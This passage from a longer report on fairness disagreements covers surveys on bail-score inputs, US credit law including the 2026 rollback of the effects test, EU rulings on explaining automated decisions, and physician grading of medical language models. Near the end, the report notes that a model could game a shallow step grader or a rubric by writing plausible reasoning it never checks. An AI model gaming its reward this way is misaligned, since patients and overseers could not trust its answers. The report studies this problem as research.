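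A single set of weights predicted verdicts with at least 80% accuracy for more than 85% of the workers. It should have failed for many of them if they weighed the properties very differently. On each input, the predicted verdicts were also about as divided as the real ones. The team concluded that most respondents reason similarly from properties to verdicts and disagree mainly because they rate the properties differently. The researchers therefore hoped that better data on the properties, especially the causal ones, could bring people closer to agreement on fairness. They did not argue that the shared rule was morally correct, and they expected it to vary between societies.

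Based on the published shares, someone who ignored the properties and always guessed the majority's verdict on each input would be right about 72% of the time. Using the property ratings raises this by about 16 percentage points, to the reported 88%. That is a real gain, but much of the accuracy comes from inputs on which nearly everyone agrees.

A rule can also predict people's judgments well without describing how they think. Suppose one person cares only whether an input is relevant, and another only whether it causes people to breach bail. If both believe that a defendant's own record is relevant and a cause, and that school grades are neither, the same rule will predict both people's judgments perfectly. They would disagree only about an input that they both considered relevant but not a cause.

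### Did the facts come before the verdict?

The bigger problem is that each respondent supplied both the property ratings and the verdict. Someone who finds it offensive to ask about a defendant's friends may then rate the answers as irrelevant and unreliable. The classifier would predict that person's verdict just as well, even though the verdict came before the ratings.

People do adjust their factual beliefs in this way. In *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013), the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less likely they thought it was to have good consequences, in both invented and real dilemmas. Moral views also affect how people judge research. Participants in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* rated studies with morally offensive conclusions as less well conducted than neutral ones, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

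Grgić-Hlača and colleagues checked whether asking about fairness changed the property ratings. A separate group rated only the properties, and the spread of their answers was very close to that in the main survey, so the fairness question is unlikely to have distorted the ratings. But people can disapprove of using a defendant's school grades without being asked, so the check does not rule out that respondents judged fairness first and rated the properties to match.

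### What "relevant" means

The properties also differ in how much they affect whether people call an input fair. In a second model, each extra point on the relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47. For someone with a 50% chance of saying "fair" at a relevance rating of 4, the chance rises to 71% at 5 and 86% at 6. An extra point for causing the outcome multiplied the odds by only 1.29, and an extra point for causing a vicious cycle multiplied them by 0.84. The two properties on which people disagreed most, causing disparity and being caused by group membership, had no detectable effect. This weakens the case for the team's emphasis on causal disagreements, although causal beliefs may also influence what people consider relevant.

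*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the survey with 2,157 people, covering bail and five other kinds of decision, including loans and hospital care. For bail, the eight properties predicted 82.6% of verdicts. But in most of the six domains, relevance alone predicted verdicts better than the other seven properties combined, and often as well as all eight. The same was true of the 2018 data.

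Some respondents may have taken "relevant" to mean "fair", in which case the classifier was partly predicting people's fairness judgments from those same judgments. To test this, Albach gave new respondents a narrower statement, that using the input would make decisions more accurate. Predictions became somewhat worse in every domain except hospital care, so some people probably had treated the two words as synonyms. But the accuracy statement alone still usually outperformed the other seven properties. This supports a simpler version of the shared rule, in which people mostly accept an input if they think it improves the decision. Researchers can measure whether an input does that, so it is more plausible that data could settle disputes.

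The rule may not apply to race, which neither bail survey included as an input. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 people which information a tool for predicting reoffending should use. Of these, 91.5% supported using criminal history, compared with 35.5% for age, 17.5% for sex and 6% for race. Participants also judged pairs of real defendants with similar records but different predicted risks, and could explain their answers. In 11 of the 13 comments that mentioned race, participants disregarded it and called the different predictions unfair. One wrote, "Race shouldn't be a factor in deciding," an objection that evidence that race improves predictions would not answer.

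Comments about age were easier to test against evidence. In 41 of the 66 comments, participants used age to justify the different predictions, mostly because they expected younger people to commit more crimes. In another 11, they used it to argue that the difference was unfair, often saying that an older defendant had had time to reform. Researchers can check how reoffending changes with age and with the time since a conviction.

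### Politics, experience and professional judgment

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up survey of 329 people, in which conservatives rated most inputs as fairer than liberals did. "Very liberal" and "very conservative" respondents differed by about one point on the seven-point scale. Yet people across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in almost the same order, so they seem to differ mainly in how readily they accept any input at all.

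Disagreement about either facts or values could explain this gap. Conservatives in the United States tend to attribute crime to individual choices and liberals to social conditions, which is partly a factual disagreement. Conservatives may also demand less justification before a court uses personal information. The follow-up did not include questions about the eight properties, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

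People who had attended a bail hearing also rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. They may have learned something about how courts use these records, or come to sympathise with defendants. Only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing. About 25 worked or had studied in law or a crime-related field, and the survey found no significant difference between their ratings and those of other respondents, but the group was too small to rule out a moderate one.

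Professionals also seem to mix facts and values. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts. Some thought the scores gave too much weight to old convictions or a lack of education, and too little to certain gun charges. Whether an old conviction still predicts anything is a factual question. But Esthappan found that many judges used "their own moral views about specific charges as yardsticks" to decide when a score was legitimate.

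Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, gave hypothetical cases to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each case included a risk estimate of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a range of 30% to 50%. How the risk was presented did not affect their decisions, and they interpreted the numbers subjectively or applied their own criteria. Professionals can therefore accept the same estimate and still disagree about whether to release someone. Neither study had professionals rate the eight properties, so it is unclear whether specialists share a moral rule as much as the 2018 respondents seemed to.

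### Splitting a dispute about friends' criminal records

Even if people do not share one moral rule, asking about each property separately can show what a particular dispute is about. For example, the 2018 survey combined the criminal records of friends and family, but a panel should consider the two separately, because defendants can choose their friends to some extent but cannot choose their parents.

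The panel also has to agree on what the score should predict. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) explains that New York law requires judges to rely on factors credibly linked to court attendance. If a friend's record predicted new arrests but not missed court dates, it would be relevant under some states' laws but not under New York's. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the choice of which outcome to predict as a value judgment.

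Each rater then scores the properties before giving a verdict, with "improves accuracy" in place of the ambiguous "relevance". Suppose rater A considers friends' records fair to use and rater B considers them unfair, and they give these scores out of seven:

| Property | Rater A | Rater B | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | Check a sample of defendants' answers against court records |
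| Improves accuracy | 6 | 2 | Compare court attendance among defendants with similar records of their own |
| Choice | 5 | 4 | Find out how common arrests are where defendants live |
| Causing disparity | 6 | 6 | None needed, since they agree |

The panel should start with accuracy, where the gap is widest and the effect on verdicts is probably largest. Some of the gap may exist because raters misunderstand the tool. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge a system by their own, often inaccurate, idea of how it works. Rater B might assume that the tool counts a friend's arrest as much as the defendant's own. The developer could correct that mistake in a sentence.

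Before anyone collects data, the panel should ask rater B, "If friends' records did improve predictions, would you accept their use?" If B says yes, a study could settle the disagreement. If B says that nobody should stay in jail because of what a friend did, the objection is moral and a study would not change it. The panel should ask A the reverse question, since A may also hold a view that no result would change. Getting both answers in advance makes it harder for either rater to dismiss an unwelcome result later.

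Suppose both agree to follow the data, and the study finds that 22% of released defendants with arrested friends miss a court date, compared with 15% of otherwise similar defendants. This supports A on prediction but not on causation, because poverty or heavy policing could make both friends' arrests and missed court dates more common. The data also cover only defendants whom judges released, so they are least informative about those whom judges considered too risky to release.

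The raters already agreed that using friends' records would harm protected groups. Even if they accept these figures, they may still disagree about how much extra accuracy would justify that harm. If a panel voted on each property separately, its vote on accuracy would not settle this question, and neither would another study of missed court dates. The legislature or court responsible for bail would have to decide it openly.

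## Credit scoring: what the law lets a lender consider

Congress made some of these decisions for American lenders in 1974, when the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbade them to discriminate by sex or marital status. It added to the list two years later. A lender may not count a forbidden fact against an applicant even if that fact predicts missed payments. Scoring models use many facts that the Act does not mention, and some of these lower the scores of one group far more than another's. For almost fifty years, federal rules applied a separate test to such facts. The government dropped that test in July 2026, and lawyers now disagree about whether the Act allowed it to.

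### The forbidden grounds

The Act covers every part of a credit transaction, whether for a mortgage or a store card. It forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, as long as the applicant can legally sign a contract. Lenders also may not penalise people for receiving public assistance, or for using their rights under consumer credit law, for example by challenging a debt collector.

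Regulation B turns the Act into detailed rules. The Federal Reserve Board wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amended the regulation in April, keeps the general rule that a lender may consider any information it has obtained, as long as it does not use the information to discriminate on a forbidden ground. Because the law only lists exclusions, a lender does not have to prove that a variable causes missed payments or that applicants would think it fair.

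Age is the only forbidden ground that a scoring model may use as a variable, and the model must first be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Its developers must have built it from data on good and bad borrowers, validated it by accepted statistical methods and kept checking it. The official commentary sets no timetable for the checks, but suggests looking at the rate of late payment in each band of scores, or at how far recent applicants differ from the people on whom the lender validated the model. A loan officer who relies on personal judgment may consider age only where it bears on a specific question, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends.

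Regulation B prohibits even a sound model from counting old age against an applicant. The model must give applicants aged 62 or over, whom the regulation defines as elderly, at least as many points for age as any younger group. Suppose a lender's data support 10 points for applicants under 30, 25 for those aged 30 to 61, and 18 for those 62 or over. The lender must raise the oldest group's points to 25, even though 18 would be more accurate, but can leave the youngest group at 10.

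### Reasons for a refusal

A lender that turns someone down must give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the notice is due within 30 days of a completed application, and the reasons must be specific. The lender has to name the main factors that lowered the score, not just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. It must name a factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repayment. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car, and the lender does not have to explain why people with old cars miss more payments. The 2026 amendments did not change the duty to give reasons.

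Finding the main factors requires a baseline. The commentary accepts either the average points of applicants who only just passed or the average points of all applicants. In this invented example, the two baselines lead to different main factors.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 25 | 38 |
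| College attended | 15 | 33 | 27 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost most on college (18 points) and payment history (15). Compared with everyone, the applicant lost most on time in the job (18) and college (12). A notice listing two reasons would include college under both methods, but payment history only under the first and time in the job only under the second. Both notices would be lawful and would truthfully describe the same model, so a model's stated reasons depend partly on which comparison group someone chose.

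### The effects test

The notice shows an applicant which facts counted but not whether the lender should have used them. Until July 2026, Regulation B addressed that question through the effects test, also called disparate impact. Under this test, using a neutral factor could be unlawful because of its unequal effect, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

The idea comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma or a test score for certain jobs. The requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they had anything to do with doing the jobs well. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it meant to discriminate. When the Federal Reserve Board revised Regulation B in 1977, it applied the same approach to credit, in three steps:

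1. The person who complains shows that a practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a group that the Act protects.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The practice is still unlawful if some other practice would meet the need about as well with a less unequal effect.

The old commentary gave the example of a bank that requires a minimum income for an overdraft. The requirement might lead the bank to reject women and minority applicants more often, but it would probably be lawful if the bank could show that the requirement was related to creditworthiness for the amount of credit involved.

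Experts could disagree at every step. Regulation B did not specify how large a gap had to be, or how much accuracy a lender had to give up for a less unequal alternative. Still, the third step made lenders compare a variable with others they could have used, which neither prediction nor a list of forbidden grounds requires.

### What the 2026 rule changed

The CFPB published its amendments on April 22, 2026, and they took effect on July 21. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Using a neutral factor violates the Act only if the factor works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender "designed or applied" it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

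This legal meaning of "proxy" is much narrower than the statistical one, because it also depends on why the lender uses the variable. A lender breaks the law if it refuses applicants from a postcode because many Black people live there, but not if it refuses the same applicants because house prices there are falling.

In its commentary on scoring systems, the CFPB deleted a warning that applicants could challenge neutral factors under the effects test. It kept a sentence stating that scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid problems of unequal treatment. This is true in that a model applies one formula to everyone, but that formula can still give one group lower scores for reasons unrelated to repayment. According to the commentary, the risk of unequal treatment arises mainly where staff combine the score with their own discretion.

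The amendments also narrowed one of the few lawful uses of a forbidden ground. Lenders may run special programs for people who would otherwise not get credit, and some of these were open only to members of a particular group. A for-profit lender can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such a program.

### The argument about the Act's wording

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and replied that "policy cannot override the law". It bases its case on the wording of the Act. To decide whether a discrimination law covers unequal effects, the Supreme Court has looked in each statute for language about consequences. The employment law in *Griggs* forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law only forbids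 lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed characteristics, and the CFPB takes that phrase to refer to a lender's reasons. It argues that the Board was wrong in 1977 to rely on congressional committee reports without analysing the text.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, contends that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects, because the Court used the phrase in *Griggs* to describe the barriers employers had to remove. This argument is fairly weak because, as the CFPB points out, the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" in that case with no apparent distinction.

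Housing law is a harder problem for the CFPB. The section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans doesn't mention consequences, and its ban on discrimination reads much like the one in the credit law. Yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the section covers unequal effects. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and the other protected traits. An appraiser who looks at the local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit law has no such exemption. Its exemptions, such as the one for age in scoring models, let lenders openly use a ground that is otherwise forbidden.

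Opponents also rely on a clause about punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. They argue that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The CFPB reads the clause as referring to degrees of intention, from recklessness to deliberate purpose.

The Act's history favours the opponents. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs* as a guide. Bills that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. Two federal appeals courts have concluded that the Act covers unequal effects and two more have assumed so, though none analysed the text closely. A judge who looks first at the wording will probably agree with the CFPB, and one who gives weight to what Congress thought it was doing will probably not. Lawyers disagree here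 much as the radiologists did over whether the word "portable" counts as evidence.

The CFPB also fears that lenders who worry about unequal results will start to consider race when they set their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent. Opponents noted that the proposal gave no examples of lenders doing this.

### Lawsuits, housing law and the states

Two non-profit groups and two companies filed the first lawsuit on May 27, 2026. The companies test lending models for discrimination and allege that they have already lost work because of the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have been operating under it since July 21. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The blog says the losing side will probably appeal and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

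The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They object to the end of the effects test, the limits on special programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer wrote for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

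The Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a judge later strikes the rule down. A refused applicant can still sue and argue that the Act covers unequal effects, since the CFPB accepts that courts have the final word on what a statute means. But the applicant would have to overcome the good-faith protection, and could expect little help from federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

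The effects test survives in other laws, including the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still applies to mortgages. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 on lending, housing and other fields, promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

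New Jersey adopted its own detailed rule covering home lending in December 2025. Romero (2026) describes the industry's objections in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The bankers argue in their lawsuit that the rule lets a person show an unequal effect with national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that the gap does not have to be large. They also object that the lender must prove that no less discriminatory method exists. They argue that the safest way to comply would be to make decisions with race in mind, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported in early September.

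A national lender may therefore need to run the effects test on its mortgages but not on its car loans. Some companies and banks told the CFPB that they would have to keep checking their models for unequal effects anyway, and asked it to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race for this purpose. The CFPB declined to put an answer in the regulation.

### One disputed variable: the applicant's college

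Some lenders use information about an applicant's college. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants.

A hypothetical lender has enough money for 17,700 personal loans. It receives 25,000 applications from white people and 5,000 from Black people. Its modeller compares three versions of a credit score. All three use income, debts and payment history, but they differ in what they use about education.

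| Education data in the model | Defaults | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 985 | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Name of college | 885 | 62% | 44% | 0.71 |
| Whether the applicant graduated, and in what subject | 900 | 61% | 49% | 0.80 |

**Prediction.** Using the name of the college prevents 100 defaults, so it passes this test. The modeller would apply no further test, because race is not an input and the college improves the forecast.

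There are at least two explanations for the link between an applicant's college and repayment. A well-known college may lead to a better-paid job, which makes repayment easier. Or rich parents may help their children both to get into that college and to pay their debts. In the second case, the college is a proxy for family wealth, which the lender does not measure. Comparing graduates of different colleges whose parents had similar wealth would help to separate the two explanations. The lender can make money either way, but using the college is riskier if the second explanation is right. If a college starts to admit many students from poor families, its name will no longer predict repayment by new applicants as it did before, but the model will keep giving them the same number of points.

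**Fairness.** People choose a college at about 18, from those that they can afford and that will admit them, and they cannot change that choice when they apply for a loan at 40. Most of the online workers in the 2018 bail survey objected to using a defendant's school record, but people may accept a variable in a lending decision that they would reject in a bail decision. Someone who believes the first explanation may also see attending the college as an achievement that should raise an applicant's score, while someone who believes the second will think the lender is rewarding applicants for having rich parents.

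**Law before July 21, 2026.** A fair-lending statistician would look at the last column of the table, where adding the name of the college lowers the ratio of approval rates from 0.90 to 0.71, an unequal effect by most standards. The lender could cite the 100 prevented defaults as its business need. The third step would then depend on the last row, where using graduation and subject instead keeps 85 of the 100 prevented defaults and approves 250 more Black applicants. If each default costs $6,000, the 15 extra defaults cost $90,000, or about $5 per loan.

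The statistician would probably say that the alternative meets the need about as well. The modeller would answer that the $90,000 still matters. More data won't settle the disagreement, because they agree on every figure in the table. Under the old rule, a lawyer would probably have advised the lender to switch, or at least to write down why it did not.

Since July 21, 2026, the federal credit rule has no longer required a comparison with the last row for a personal loan. The lawyer now asks why the lender uses the college's name. It is an unlawful proxy if a manager proposed it to turn away graduates of historically Black colleges, but it is probably lawful if the modeller simply found that it predicted default.

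The harder case is a lender that sees the ratio of 0.71 and keeps the variable anyway. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intending an effect means acting because of it, not merely in spite of it. A court that applied this distinction to lending would probably side with the lender. The CFPB also left it to the courts to decide whether statistics alone could prove intentional discrimination.

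The statistician's preferred model may now worry the lawyer too. This lender has money for only 17,700 loans, so if it changes the model, it will approve 250 more Black applicants and 250 fewer white ones. Opponents of the 2026 rule told the CFPB that credit, unlike college admissions, is not a contest for a limited number of places, but that is true of a lender that approves everyone below a certain level of risk, not of this one. If the lender made the change only to improve the ratio, a rejected white applicant might argue that it had acted because of race. The lender would be safer if it could also show that using graduation and subject makes the score more stable or easier to explain.

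If the same lender offered mortgages, housing law would still require the old analysis, and the lawyer might give the opposite advice about the same variable.

The law settles only part of this dispute. The model may not contain race, it may consider the applicant's age only within limits, and the lender must tell a refused applicant if the college was a main reason for the refusal. These requirements apply however accurate the model is. The lender's staff still have to decide whether the college is good evidence of ability to repay, whether its link with family wealth matters, and whether preventing 15 defaults justifies refusing 250 people. They also have to run separate tests for hidden proxies to find out whether the remaining variables let the model reconstruct race.

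### Actuaries and European courts

The Actuarial Standards Board's 2005 version of Actuarial Standard of Practice 12 covers how American actuaries, who set prices and reserves for insurers and pension funds, sort people into groups by risk. An actuary should choose characteristics related to the expected outcome, but does not have to show that they cause it. Past claims or other reliable data can establish the relationship. An actuary who found that graduates of some colleges made fewer insurance claims could therefore group people by college without knowing the reason for the difference, unless a law forbade it.

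This standard is practical because insurers can seldom run experiments to find out what causes accidents or deaths. Regulation B's requirement that scoring systems be statistically sound also concerns prediction. A specialist who rejects the college because it does not cause repayment is applying a stricter test than either the actuaries' standard or Regulation B. That may be good policy, but the specialist should not present it as a legal requirement.

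European Union law puts more emphasis on explanation. Its General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it worked, but would not disclose the weights. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left unprotected, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the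 scoring company was not responsible for the refusal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

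For the applicant in the earlier table, an American notice might list "college attended" as a reason. A European explanation might add that the same application with a degree from another college would have succeeded. This gives the applicant a better basis for a complaint because it shows how much the college mattered. The two rulings do not decide whether a lender may consider the college, so the applicant would need another law, such as one against discrimination, to stop the lender from using it.

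## Medical language models: physicians who grade answers and reasoning steps

A language model that answers medical questions writes whole paragraphs, so the physicians who oversee it need a way to show which parts are good or bad. In lending, by contrast, a lender can name the few factors that lowered an applicant's score, and a lawyer can check each one against the law. Some physicians write short requirements that an answer should meet. Others read the model's reasoning line by line and mark the wrong steps.

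HealthBench, a test set that OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers against written requirements called rubric criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test set for medical cases in China, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and each carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, does the routine grading.

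Rubric marks are only partly feedback on a model's reasons, because criteria often concern the content of an answer and only sometimes the reason behind it. For example, a model can meet the criterion "Advises against ibuprofen" by advising everyone against ibuprofen. "Explains that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin" does concern a reason, but the grader sees only the reason the model wrote down, which may not be what produced the answer.

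### From criteria to a training reward

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, used criteria of this kind to train a model for hospital doctors. The reward for an answer is

reward = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

with any result below 0 raised to 0. Suppose an 80-year-old who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what to take for back pain. The table scores three invented answers.

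| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +8 | Met | Met | Met |
| Gives warfarin as the reason | +5 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol with a dose limit | +4 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Recommends aspirin for the pain | −9 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 12/17 = 0.71 | 17/17 = 1.00 | 4/17 = 0.24 |

In training, the model writes four or eight answers to the same question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. Answer 2 scores higher than answer 1 only because it gives the reason. If a stricter grader marked that criterion as not met because the explanation was too vague, the two answers would tie at 0.71, and training would no longer favour answer 2 over answer 1.

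A dispute can matter even more if the scoring has a threshold. *ClinConsensus* sets 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. If one physician counts 10 criteria as met and another counts 9, the answer earns credit only from the first.

A language model, not physicians, wrote the criteria that Nagar and colleagues used. It first read the patient's whole hospital record, including what happened after the moment the question was about. The criteria therefore tend to treat whatever the care team did next as correct, although another physician might have chosen differently. The researchers reduced this risk by leaving out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years.

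Four physicians then checked the criteria for 230 cases. Two orthopaedic surgeons, who reviewed spine patients, judged 83% of the criteria relevant and rewrote or added a few. Two family doctors, who reviewed patients with obesity, judged 94% relevant and rewrote none.

The two pairs also wanted different things from an answer. The reward increases with each useful item an answer includes, and the trained model wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. In blind comparisons with GPT-5's answers, the surgeons preferred the trained model's 86% of the time, and the family doctors did so 48% of the time. The surgeons wanted a complete list because "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors thought that ordering every possible test was "not the wisest" use of limited resources. The pairs could therefore agree on which tests an answer listed but disagree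 about whether it should list them all. With only two physicians per specialty and different patients for each pair, the study cannot show that specialty caused the difference.

### Where the disagreement in HealthBench lies

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studies the part of HealthBench in which physicians did the grading. This part contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one model answer paired with one of 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

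The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of judgments, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. Relative to that chance rate, the physicians' actual agreement gives a kappa a little below 0.4, which is lower than the usual range for Gleason grading.

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition to look for the source of the differences. Each "met" counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0. The variance measures how widely these numbers spread around their average, and the method divides it among possible sources. Suppose half the judgments concern a criterion that answers meet 90% of the time, and half concern one they meet 60% of the time. The overall average is 0.75, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Each criterion's average is 0.15 away from the overall average, so the choice of criterion contributes 0.15²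 = 0.0225, or 12% of the total.

In HealthBench, the physician's identity explains 2.4% of the variance in "met" marks, the criterion explains 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the individual case. A typical physician's rate of "met" marks is therefore only about 7 percentage points from the average. Few physicians are consistently strict or lenient, so replacing the harshest ones would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

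They treat the whole 81.8% as inconsistency in physicians' judgments, which overstates the inconsistency. The 81.8% also includes real differences between answers, since some meet a criterion and others do not, even when both physicians agree on which ones do. The published figures allow a rough correction. Disagreement between pairs of physicians contributes a variance of half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. About 58% of the total variance is therefore disagreement over particular cases, and about 23% is real differences between answers that the physicians agree on.

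Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree about. The criterion being graded explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, less than it explained of the variation in the marks themselves. No medical specialty differed clearly from any other. Criteria that called for a value judgment led to slightly more disagreement, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. A program that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than guessing.

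Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately agreed on the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 0.15 (0.132/0.868) in conversations without uncertainty, and 2.55 times as high where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on the odds. This does not show that physicians agree about uncertain questions in medicine, because they were grading answers, not choosing treatments. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer makes clear the evidence is mixed.

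Borgohain and Mariathas compared different conversations and did not add the missing facts to any of them, so their result does not prove that missing context caused the extra disagreement. The vague conversations may have been harder to grade for other reasons.

The data have other gaps. Exactly two physicians graded the answer in 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements were ties. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency. Inconsistency could be large. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The physicians' marks also came without reasons. A physician who marked a criterion as not met may have overlooked a sentence, doubted the medical claim or wanted firmer wording.

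### Marking individual steps

Physicians can give more precise feedback by marking each step of a model's reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which step 5 invents a blood test result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on this result, but the reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma. A physician who graded only the diagnosis would approve the response.

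The researchers collected questions from seven medical datasets, along with reasoning written by experts or generated by language models. Language models then planted errors of 14 kinds, such as removing a safety check, reversing the order of events or applying an adult dose to a child. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results and could correct the proposed error labels they were shown. On 1,000 of the altered chains of reasoning, two physicians worked independently, and they agreed on whether a step was wrong for 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

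This is much higher than the agreement in HealthBench, but the comparison favors step marking. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than natural ones. Both physicians also saw the same proposed labels, which stayed in place unless they changed them, so two physicians who accepted every label would agree perfectly. The 84.7% also measures only agreement on whether a step is wrong. If one physician marks a step for a missed allergy and the other for an outdated guideline, they count as agreeing.

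The team also required at least two of three language models to support a physician's correction before accepting it. It discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the corrections failed this vote, and these questions may have included some of the most informative disagreements. The public release includes the original annotations and the models' votes, so other researchers can apply a different rule.

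Zheng and colleagues used the final labels to train a small language model to mark each reasoning step as right or wrong. Developers can use its scores as a process reward or to choose among another model's answers. The team tested the second use with 64 candidate answers per question. Weighting each answer's vote by its step scores raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points over an ordinary majority vote. Choosing the answer with the best step scores was less accurate than voting in five of six tests.

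The physicians' corrections improved the grader. When trained with them, it found 77% of the wrong steps, up from 70% without them, and flagged at least one step in 2.1% of error-free chains, down from 5.6%. It caught 97.5% of steps with a wrong number, 69% of those with a missed safety check and only 53% of those that skipped a prerequisite, such as checking kidney function before a scan that uses contrast dye. Omissions are harder to catch because there may be nothing false in the text.

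The grader's verdicts also depended surprisingly little on the patient. When the team replaced each question with one about an unrelated patient, the grader gave the same verdict on 97% of steps. It should have rejected many of the steps it had correctly accepted before, because they no longer fitted the case. The grader seems to use a shortcut, judging a step largely by how it reads. A model trained to score well with this grader could learn to write plausible steps without checking them against the patient's details.

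### Sorting disputes by kind

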